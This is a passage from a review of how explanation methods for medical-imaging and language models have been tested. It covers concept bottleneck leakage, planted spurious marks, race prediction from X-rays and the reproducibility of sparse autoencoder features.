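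This doesn't contradict the 2023 study, which used different data and did not compute TCAV scores. But it weakens the kind of evidence behind the retinopathy finding. Both retinopathy studies relied mainly on the scores agreeing with medical knowledge, and here scores that did so came from vectors that did not represent their concepts.

The method also did not show whether the melanoma network used rulers. The classifiers recognised rulers and dark image borders with 80% to 90% accuracy, much better than they recognised the clinical concepts, but the ruler concept raised the melanoma score in one layer and lowered it in another.

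### Predicting the concepts first

One reason for the poor melanoma vectors may be that an ordinary network has no need to represent doctors' concepts clearly. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained networks to predict the concepts. The network has two stages,

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ converts the image $x$ into one number per concept and $f$ computes the diagnosis from those numbers alone. A doctor can read the concept values, change one and see how the diagnosis changes.

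Koh and colleagues' medical example used 36,369 knee X-rays from a study of osteoarthritis. The network predicted ten features that radiologists had recorded, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. They trained the second stage in three ways and compared the results with those of an ordinary network. The table gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the radiologists' grade that gives extra weight to large misses.

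| Network | How the second stage learns | Error in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the radiologists' concept values | 0.435 |
| Sequential | From the values that the finished first stage predicts | 0.418 |
| Joint | At the same time as the first stage | 0.418 |
| Ordinary | No concepts | 0.441 |

Adding the concepts did not make the grades less accurate, and it made the concepts easier to recover. The predicted concept values had an average correlation of 0.84 with the radiologists' readings, compared with 0.72 for the values a linear classifier recovered from the ordinary network.

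Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist who corrects the network's mistakes by replacing its predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They wrote that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but that showing this would require careful studies with people. The simulation probably makes the method look better than it is. Radiologists use these same features to assign the grade, so supplying the true values gives the network much of the information that determines the right answer.

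Correction also failed when Koh and colleagues trained the two stages jointly and gave the concepts very little weight relative to the grade. Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the second stage had learned to use numbers that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

### Extra information in the concept values

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) found a mismatch even at the weight that Koh's group had recommended. They used the same knee X-rays but allowed each network only one concept, then compared it with a predictor trained only on the radiologists' true value for that concept. If the network's number contained only the concept, it should not have predicted the grade much better than the true value did.

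| Concepts available | Error using the true values | Error of the joint network |
|---|---|---|
| First concept only | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Seventh concept only | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Tenth concept only | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| All ten | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The joint network did almost as well with only the tenth concept as with all ten. The value labelled as this concept must therefore have held much other information about the knee. This is called leakage, and it is possible because a concept value is a decimal number rather than a yes or no. For example, a network could output 0.90 for "bone spur" when the joint space is normal and 0.93 when it is narrow. A doctor would read both as "probably a bone spur", but the second stage can use the difference.

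Of the results here, this one comes closest to contradicting a published medical finding, because it used the same data, training method and weight on the concepts. It doesn't change Koh's accuracy and correction results, but it undermines the practice of reading a jointly trained network's concept values as the full reasons for its grade. It doesn't measure leakage in the original ten-concept network. The true values of all ten concepts predict the grade far better than that network does, and the comparison can't reveal leakage in that case.

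The independent networks did about as well as the true values on most single concepts, so they showed little sign of leakage. In Koh's experiment, independent training raised the error in the grade only from 0.418 to 0.435. A hospital that wants trustworthy concept values might accept that increase.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to check where in the image each concept came from. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They published these maps only for birds and acknowledged that the heat map methods might be unsuitable. Given how those methods performed on chest X-rays, the maps are weak evidence that concepts depend on the wrong part of an image, and they don't show that the knee networks had this fault.

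Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when the first stage learns the concepts without access to the final task. They trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. The correct answer to both was always no, so the true labels were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second stage that received the predicted probabilities still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it looks like a 4, so it contains information about the digit's shape.

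They found that some natural remedies also fail. Adding spare numbers for information outside the listed concepts did not keep that information out of the concept values, and neither did forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated. Even when each value is rounded to yes or no, a large enough set of values can still encode other information. All of these experiments used digits or artificial data, so they show how leakage can happen but not how much of it a medical model has.

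### Repairs, and an argument for leaving leakage in

Later papers propose fixes to control what each component of the bottleneck can contain. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) argues for taking the network's uncertainty about each concept into account. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a term to the training loss that penalises a component for holding information beyond its own concept. This targets the problem directly, because ordinary training only rewards a component for predicting its concept.

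Some researchers don't regard leakage as a defect, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggests. One argument for tolerating it is that a list of concepts is rarely complete. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) notes that medical models restricted to concepts lose accuracy because they leave out useful information in the image. Leakage can restore some of that information, as the single-concept knee networks showed. A hospital that mainly wants accurate grades could reasonably accept leakage, but it should not then present the concept values as the whole explanation.

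### Does correcting concepts help in other diseases?

Storås and Sundgaard also built a concept bottleneck model for retinopathy, which predicted six signs of the disease and then a grade. They trained it on the only public collection they had with labels for both. The model correctly graded 55.0% of new images from that collection but only 24.8% of images from all four collections. An ordinary network trained on far more data correctly graded 81.2% of the images from all four.

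The researchers concluded that correcting concepts was a great advantage, but their figures are less clear. When they corrected the wrong concepts in every test image, the accuracy averaged across levels rose from 56.0% to 59.0%, but the overall share of correct grades fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. When they corrected only the images that the model had graded wrongly, the overall share rose to 64.6%. The difference suggests that correcting real mistakes in the concepts also changed around a tenth of all grades from right to wrong. A doctor can't avoid this by correcting only the wrongly graded images, because the doctor doesn't know which ones they are. The replacement values may be part of the cause, since the researchers used extreme values from the training data to stand for "present" and "absent".

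*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examined attempts to make such corrections safer. Suppose a woman has breast cancer and a model gives this a probability of 60%. Correcting one concept raises the probability to 80%, which helps, and correcting another lowers it to 50%, which does harm. In a second model, the same corrections move the probability from 60% to only 61% and 59%. They do less harm, but they also lose nearly all of the benefit.

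Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound images, for which expert readers had described six features, such as the margin and orientation of a lump. They trained some networks to do well on average over the possible corrections and others to do well under the worst one. Worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the benefit by more in all 21 combinations of training and test data, so the corrected predictions were worse than with average-case training.

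Both kinds of network started from the same prediction, to isolate the effect of the corrections. The result therefore doesn't compare the networks as a hospital would use them, and the networks with worst-case training had a slightly higher AUC before any correction. As in the knee study, the corrections came from recorded labels, not from a doctor working with the model. The study doesn't contradict Koh's result, but it shows that a low rate of harmful corrections doesn't establish that corrections help.

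### Concepts named by language models

Concept bottleneck models normally need experts to label every training image, which is why the retinopathy model had so little data. A language model can easily generate concepts for each diagnosis, but they may not suit the images. *V2C-CBM* (2025), which is not about medicine, found that many concepts from language models were not visible in a picture, and that others combined several attributes, so nobody could tell which attribute the model used.

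*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) tries to connect the suggested names to a classifier without retraining it. A language model proposes concepts for each diagnosis, and a second model that matches images to text marks where each concept appears. The method then looks for patterns in the classifier's activity that fit those locations. The paper reports that inserting or deleting the resulting concepts affected the classifier's decisions on everyday and medical images. Because this tests the effect of a change, it gives better evidence that the patterns affect the classifier's decisions than a TCAV score that agrees with a textbook does. Whether each pattern has the right name still depends on how well the second model matches medical terms to medical images.

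Language models that accept images can also classify a picture and explain their answer. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four such models to classify photographs of objects, textures, flowers and pets. They varied the explanation required, from none to statements in formal logic. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with formal logic, or about 15 more errors in 416 answers. Another language model graded the explanations on qualities such as clarity and whether the picture showed the features they mentioned. An explanation can score perfectly on both even if those features had no effect on the model's answer.

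## 2021 to 2026: unsuspected faults, and findings that held up

By 2021, researchers had documented enough misleading heat maps that some doubted whether hospitals should ask for explanations at all. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that current methods can't show a doctor whether a particular prediction is right, and recommended thorough validation instead. Rudin had already pointed out that a heat map doesn't show how a model uses the region it marks. A commentary in Communications of the ACM explains that people tend to fill this gap by assuming the model used whatever they would have considered most important, so doctors may miss its mistakes.

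Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* that July. They said explanations added after training give people "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises Ghassemi and colleagues as arguing that explanations can help people study a model in general but not judge its output for one patient. Cinà and colleagues disagree with much of the criticism of explainable AI, but both sides accept that developers might benefit from explanations.

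### What a developer can do with an explanation

Unlike a doctor with one patient, a developer can compare explanations across thousands of cases, alter the inputs, retrain the model and go back to the raw data. *Clinical deployment environments*, from 2022, makes the case for this kind of troubleshooting. It accepts that explanations can't settle whether a recommendation is correct, but argues that problems in an opaque model can stay hidden and so go unfixed.

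Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations can save money, because clinical trials are slow and expensive, and many fail. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically implausible, the developer can drop the model before starting a trial. They don't suggest that explanations could replace the trial.

Two earlier cases support them: the asthma curve and the implausible microbes in the cancer models.

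Cinà and colleagues also argue that the criticism applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while a doctor knows what a glucose level is and can judge whether it should matter. The distinction is fair, but it assumes that a column contains what its name suggests, which was not true of the shrimp virus column, despite its clear name.

It is less certain how much developers benefit from explanation tools in practice. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* argues that the tools have had limited impact on developers so far. Developers also need to find faults that nobody has thought of, which is harder than recognising surgical ink that anyone can see in a photograph.

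### Faults that nobody had named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal faults that users don't already suspect by deliberately building faulty models. One network sorted children's hand X-rays by bone age. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that the network would associate the tag with that group. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

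They confirmed each fault with an intervention test, adding the mark to images that the network had placed in some other group. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the group associated with the mark, and as sound only if less than 10% switched for every mark. They therefore knew what a correct explanation should show.

The table gives their results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The numbers are average SSIM scores, where 1 means identical maps.

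| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty network relied on it. But the maps of the sound network, which ignored the tag, resembled the ideal map nearly as much (first two rows). Some of this resemblance may come from the measure, since two maps that are dark over the same large area score high whatever else they show. Even so, a developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network was faulty.

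The last row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. This is clearly right for Guided Backprop, because the two networks' maps were very similar. The other three methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so their maps did differ between the two networks. A developer would still find that difference hard to use, because they normally have no sound copy of the network for comparison, and the retraining tests on chest X-rays had already shown that the maps of two ordinary networks can differ just as much.

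*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), published later that year, was a reply to roughly this point. It measured how much information explanations carry about whether a network relies on a spurious marker. The explanations often carried a good deal, but in forms that people could not see. Information that only software can extract doesn't help someone looking at a heat map, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

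Concept activation vectors detected reliance on the tag and the stripes only when Adebayo and colleagues tested those concepts by name. When the researchers tested only clinical concepts, the scores of faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable, so a developer would have to suspect the tag already to find it this way. Neither the heat maps nor the concept scores detected reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

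Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The task used dog breeds, not X-rays. Only some participants were warned about possible spurious markers. Influence functions, one of the methods participants saw, pick out the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median answers.

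| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, a neutral answer, but participants did not conclude that it was faulty. A hospital might well put a model with a neutral rating into use.

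### Planted marks in chest X-rays

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reported better results for some methods on a somewhat easier problem. The researchers trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added one of three marks to a share of the positive training images, ranging from none to all: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that covered the lower edge. Accuracy could not reveal the fault, because the test images had the same marks in the same proportion. When every positive image had a mark, the AUC was almost perfect.

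They measured how many of the mark's pixels were among the 10% an explanation ranked highest, using only images where adding the mark reversed the prediction. SHAP did best among the methods applied to an ordinary network. It was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the vertical lines. SHAP scored whole patches of the image, and a small tag can fit inside one patch, whereas a long thin line crosses many.

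Attri-Net gave the most balanced results. It draws a map for each disease and then makes its prediction from those maps with logistic regression. Sun and colleagues take the results as some support for Rudin's argument for readable models. The evidence covers only one such model and one diagnosis, and they dropped a second candidate because it needed lengthy tuning for each experiment.

Guided Backprop highlighted the marks about equally whether or not the training data contained any. This fits the false alarms in the hand X-ray study, but the test has a flaw. Sun and colleagues say an ideal method should score 0 when the training data had no marks, because the network has not learned to use them. But they scored only images for which the mark had reversed the prediction, so the mark must have affected those predictions, and a good method might reasonably score above 0.

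Sun and colleagues scored the maps using the known locations of the marks. Their results show that SHAP and Attri-Net often highlight a planted mark when it matters, but not that a person who had never heard of the mark would notice it and recognise it as a fault. They name experiments with people as the next step.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes BEE, a method that lists concepts a classifier associates with each label. The researchers applied it to a text model that reads notes on chest X-rays and decides whether they report a finding. BEE's search turned up an association between the phrase "chest examination" and the answer "no finding". This made sense once the researchers looked at the data, because notes on healthy patients often say that the examination showed nothing, while other notes name the disease.

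The cue was tested by adding the phrase to every note, which should not change the correct answer. The model then caught 2.2% fewer of the notes with findings. It also assigned "no finding" to a test sentence that used such phrases but plainly stated that the patient had signs of disease. The method had found a real cue, although the cue's average effect was small.

### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, including Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, trained networks to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or white (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). Most radiologists had thought this impossible. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new chest X-rays from the collection used in training, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other collections. The networks could also predict race from chest CT scans,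 mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues had predicted race with an AUC of only 0.66, on 1,296 chest X-rays from another hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suspected that the earlier study's training method explained the low score, but they could not check without access to those images. Their own, much larger external tests establish that many medical images contain information about race that a network can learn to use.

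The researchers then tried to find the cue. They first checked whether other facts about the patients could account for the result.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these performed nearly as well as the networks. The networks also did about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. One result suggests that disease plays some role, because the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

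Altering the images did not isolate the cue either. Removing the brightest pixels, which include most of the bone, hardly changed the AUC. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Covering the regions that heat maps highlighted reduced the AUC, but never below 0.67. Gichoya and colleagues described the heat maps and related experiments as "non-contributory".

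A heat map can only show where a cue is. If the cue is a slight difference in contrast or brightness across the whole image, every region contains it, so none stands out. The blurred backgrounds caused a similar problem for Adebayo and colleagues, as did the overall differences in pixel values in the COVID-19 X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues had considered differences in how hospitals take X-rays. Networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of machine still recognised race. The researchers wrote that in two of the collections, all patients were X-rayed in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", but later studies questioned that assumption.

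*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (December 2022) examined ultrasound videos of the heart. It reports that networks predicted age and sex well, including at another institution, but predicted race less accurately, and that the race predictions did not carry over well. The experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differed between the groups. This doesn't contradict the X-ray results, because an ultrasound scan may contain less information about race. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, argued that confounders play a similar part in chest X-rays. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the cue lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy.

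Lotter tested the technical explanation in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). Using two public chest X-ray collections, Lotter varied properties such as the contrast range and how much of the body the image included, and found that the predictions of race shifted, partly because these properties differed between racial groups in the original hospital data. This intervention identified something the networks respond to, which the heat maps had not done, but it doesn't show that technical factors explain most of an AUC above 0.95.

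The result also had a practical use, whether or not these technical differences turn out to be the main cue. Earlier research had found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. Lotter reduced this gap by adjusting for the technical differences, without giving the model any information about race.

The claim that diagnostic models use race is harder to establish. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability", but they had trained their networks to predict race, so the experiments could not show what a network trained to detect disease relies on. The heat maps in the hospital-marker study had the same limitation.

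A 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper by Yang and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence. The models that best predicted patients' demographics also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups, according to the MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, republished by Everyday AI. One would expect this correlation across models if they used demographic information as a shortcut, but it could also have another cause, such as training data with fewer or poorer images of some groups.

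### A sign of colon cancer that pathologists could use

A few explanations have led to findings that held up in later tests. In one of the best examples, *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the survival of patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer from tissue slides. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 on two validation sets.

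To find out what the scores reflected, they used another network to group small patches of tissue by appearance, and measured how well the amount of each kind of tissue on a slide predicted the model's score. Standard clinical features, such as tumour grade, explained 18% of the variation in the scores, while the tissue groups explained 73% to 80%. The group most strongly associated with a high risk score showed clusters of poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat. After learning what it looked like, people could identify it with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

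Next, L'Imperio and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, asked two pathologists to look for the feature without the model in slides from 258 patients treated in Italy. They found it in 120 patients. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature had a death rate about 1.55 times as high as the others (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). When the feature was widespread, the ratio was 1.87. The pathologists agreed 90% of the time on whether it was widespread.

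The adjustment matters because stage partly depends on how far a tumour has grown through the bowel wall, and the fat lies beyond the wall. Without the adjustment, the feature might only have been another measure of stage. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the lower end of the first interval is close to 1, which would mean no difference. The second study used new patients, but some of the original researchers took part, so the team was not entirely independent.

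This is a successful external test of the disease claim, in the sense used for the pneumonia model at the start. It is stronger than most because the pathologists had to recognise the sign themselves, so the result could not come from a scanner artefact that only a network can detect. It is weaker evidence for the model claim, because the analysis of tissue groups was a correlation and the model could have relied on something that tends to occur alongside the fat. This hardly matters to pathologists, because the sign is useful to them even if the model used something else. Certifying the model would still require an intervention test.

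### Alzheimer's heat maps and 77 earlier studies

In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns reported in a large meta-analysis of neuroimaging studies*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people, then drew heat maps with three methods. They compared these with a map that combined 77 earlier studies of where the disease reduces brain tissue. Those studies did not use the scans on which the networks were trained.

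All three methods highlighted regions that overlapped with the combined map, and all did better than maps from a support vector machine. Integrated gradients did best, despite poor results on chest X-rays.

This comparison is much stronger than judging a few maps by eye, because the researchers measured the overlap against independent evidence. It supports the claim that the networks' maps reflect known effects of the disease. But the networks may have used only some of the affected regions, and a map covering all of them would then score well without showing what the networks used. The overlap also cannot rule out an error common to all the brain scans, like the artefact that Colliot and colleagues imagined for the hippocampus.

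Without such a benchmark, agreement between heat maps and clinicians can be much weaker evidence. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) had two dermatologists compare heat maps of 100 melanomas with three clinical signs: asymmetry, irregular borders and varied colour. Grad-CAM's maps agreed fully or partly with these signs 93.6% of the time. However, the study included only melanomas that the network had classified correctly, and the researchers had removed most of the background before classification, so the maps had little besides the lesion to highlight.

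The scoring was also generous. The dermatologists judged asymmetry by whether the four quarters of the heat map differed in shape and colour. But the colours show how much credit each area gets for the network's prediction, so an uneven map doesn't mean that the network detected an uneven mole. The study shows that dermatologists found the maps plausible, which was part of its aim, but it doesn't test whether the network used the three signs.

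### Asking doctors what changed

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used dermatologists' knowledge to audit five skin classifiers. For each classifier, they used generative networks to alter photographs until its prediction changed. Dermatologists then compared the altered images and described the differences. Some of the team had earlier exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 models.

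The audit found that the classifiers relied partly on signs that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not affect the diagnosis.

This method avoids much of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues described, because nobody has to name the cue before the search begins. It can also reveal a cue such as colour balance, which has no location for a heat map to mark. The altered images change the prediction, so the evidence is closer to an intervention test than to a heat map. But several things may change at once, as with the altered COVID-19 X-rays, and the dermatologists can only describe differences they can see. A suspected cue still needs a separate test that changes only that cue.

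### How many papers use explanations, and how many test them

Studies like these take far more work than adding a heat map to a paper. *AI in Histopathology Explorer for comprehensive analysis of the evolving AI landscape* (Ma, Jamdade and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 1,400 studies that applied deep learning to images of tissue and cells between 2015 and 2023. Only 28% used any explanation method, and more than three quarters of those appeared after 2020. Class activation maps and their variants, including Grad-CAM, were the most common method, at 53%.

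The share of studies that tested their explanations is much harder to establish. Ma and colleagues scored papers on seven aspects of quality, including external validation of the model and availability of code, but not on whether anyone had checked the explanation. Nearly 40% of the studies tested their methods on more than one group of patients. Those tests measured the models' performance, and a model can perform well on a new group while its heat maps remain unfaithful. About 46% of the studies shared neither data nor code, which makes it difficult for anyone else to test the explanations.

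The review describes a study that plotted a network's internal activity and found that images with lymph node metastases formed a cluster, "proving that the model identified relevant features". This is weak evidence, because the cluster shows only that the network separates these images from others. A network that had learned to recognise a particular scanner could produce the same cluster if most of the images with metastases came from that scanner.

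Reviewers also mean different things by "testing". *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) treats transparency as a relationship between a system and its users, and therefore calls for evaluations with users, which don't test faithfulness. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), a review of work from 2023 to 2025, lists the failures of current explanation methods among the barriers to trust. Combining user ratings, overlap with a doctor's outline and intervention tests in one count would produce a percentage with no clear meaning.

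The 28% can't be used to calculate a replication rate either. It counts papers that used an explanation method, many of which may make no specific claim about what their model relies on. Claims that were made but not tested are neither confirmed nor refuted, and some of the untested heat maps are probably right.

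## 2024 to 2026: the same tests applied to the insides of language models

Concept activation vectors detected a planted hospital tag only when researchers tested for tags by name. Sparse autoencoders might avoid this problem, because they extract features from a network's internal activity before anyone names them. Researchers developed them mainly for large language models but have also tried them on medical images. In 2025, several groups began testing them in much the same ways others had tested heat maps.

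### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose one layer of a network represents each input as a list of numbers $x$. A common hypothesis is that the network fits more ideas into this list than it has numbers, by giving each idea its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It computes an activity $f_i$ for each feature, then rebuilds $x$ from the features' directions $d_i$:

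$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained the autoencoder to minimise the average of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For example, two features of length 1 along the axes can rebuild $x = (3, 4)$ with activities of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with an activity of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore tends to produce a separate feature for a common combination.

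Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or part of a word). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception or to security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies. They also acknowledged having no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's original activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

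### Writing reports on chest X-rays

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder to write radiology reports. An existing image network turned each chest X-ray into 768 numbers, and the autoencoder expanded these into 49,152 possible features. To write a short description of a feature, a language model read the radiologists' reports for the X-rays that most activated that feature. For a new X-ray, the language model combined the descriptions of the active features into a report.

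The reports were fairly accurate. Their F1 score, averaged over 14 common findings, was 34.3 out of 100. CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans, scored 22.5, copying the report of the most similar training X-ray scored 25.5, and the best specialised system scored 41.6. The features must therefore contain a good deal of information about disease.

The descriptions are harder to trust, because the language model that wrote them was never given an X-ray. For example, a feature might respond to the look of portable scans, which are usually taken of very ill patients. Reports on these patients often mention fluid and tubes, so the language model might name the feature "fluid in the lungs". Using that name would often produce correct reports in the same hospital, but it would produce false ones in a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone.

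Abdulaal and colleagues ran an intervention test on two features, one for pacemakers and one for an enlarged heart. They raised or lowered the feature, converted the result back into the image network's 768 numbers, and had an image generator draw the matching X-ray. The pacemaker or the enlarged heart appeared and disappeared as expected. This is good evidence that those two features are labeled correctly, but the test did not cover the rest of the 49,152 features.

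The researchers called their system "verifiably faithful" to the image network, but their main experiments did not include a retraining test or an external test of the features. They trained and tested the system on a single public collection. Halving the number of features in the autoencoder lowered a measure of the reports' factual accuracy from 33.8 to 29.5, but that comparison doesn't show whether the same features appeared at each size.

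### Training the autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a retraining test on language models. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the directions the two features read from had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and so did the directions they wrote to.

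Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features. Training more autoencoders increased the share of features with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

In the clinical retraining tests, a heat map could change because the network itself had changed. Here, both autoencoders explained the same fixed network, so their features must have differed for another reason. One possible reason is that a network can have several correct descriptions. One autoencoder might learn a feature for fluid in the left lung and another for fluid in the right, while a second learns one for fluid anywhere and one for anything on the left. The pairing would count these as different features, although each set might describe the patients well. Paulo and Belrose take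 a similar view, and conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. A language model could often describe them accurately, and one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This matters for anyone hoping to prove a model safe by listing its features, because a feature missing from the list may turn up in a run with a different seed.

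The result depends on the design of the autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared, but with smaller autoencoders and the loss shown above. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active and drops the penalty. They confirmed that the older design was more stable. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding features reduced it.

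They also found a likely flaw in a study that had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The Google DeepMind team that made the autoencoders used in the study told them it had started every one from the same random seed, so some of the agreement between layers may have come from the shared starting point.

Researchers were still studying the reproducibility problem in October 2026. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

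### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the random-weight test from the work on heat maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

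They scored the features with a standard automated method. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in new passages are where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The control scored close to chance.

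The explanations of the random networks could still be correct. Different words enter even a random network as different lists of numbers, so a feature that responds only to the word "lung" would be real and easy to describe. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar point about heat maps. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, but not that the network learned the feature.

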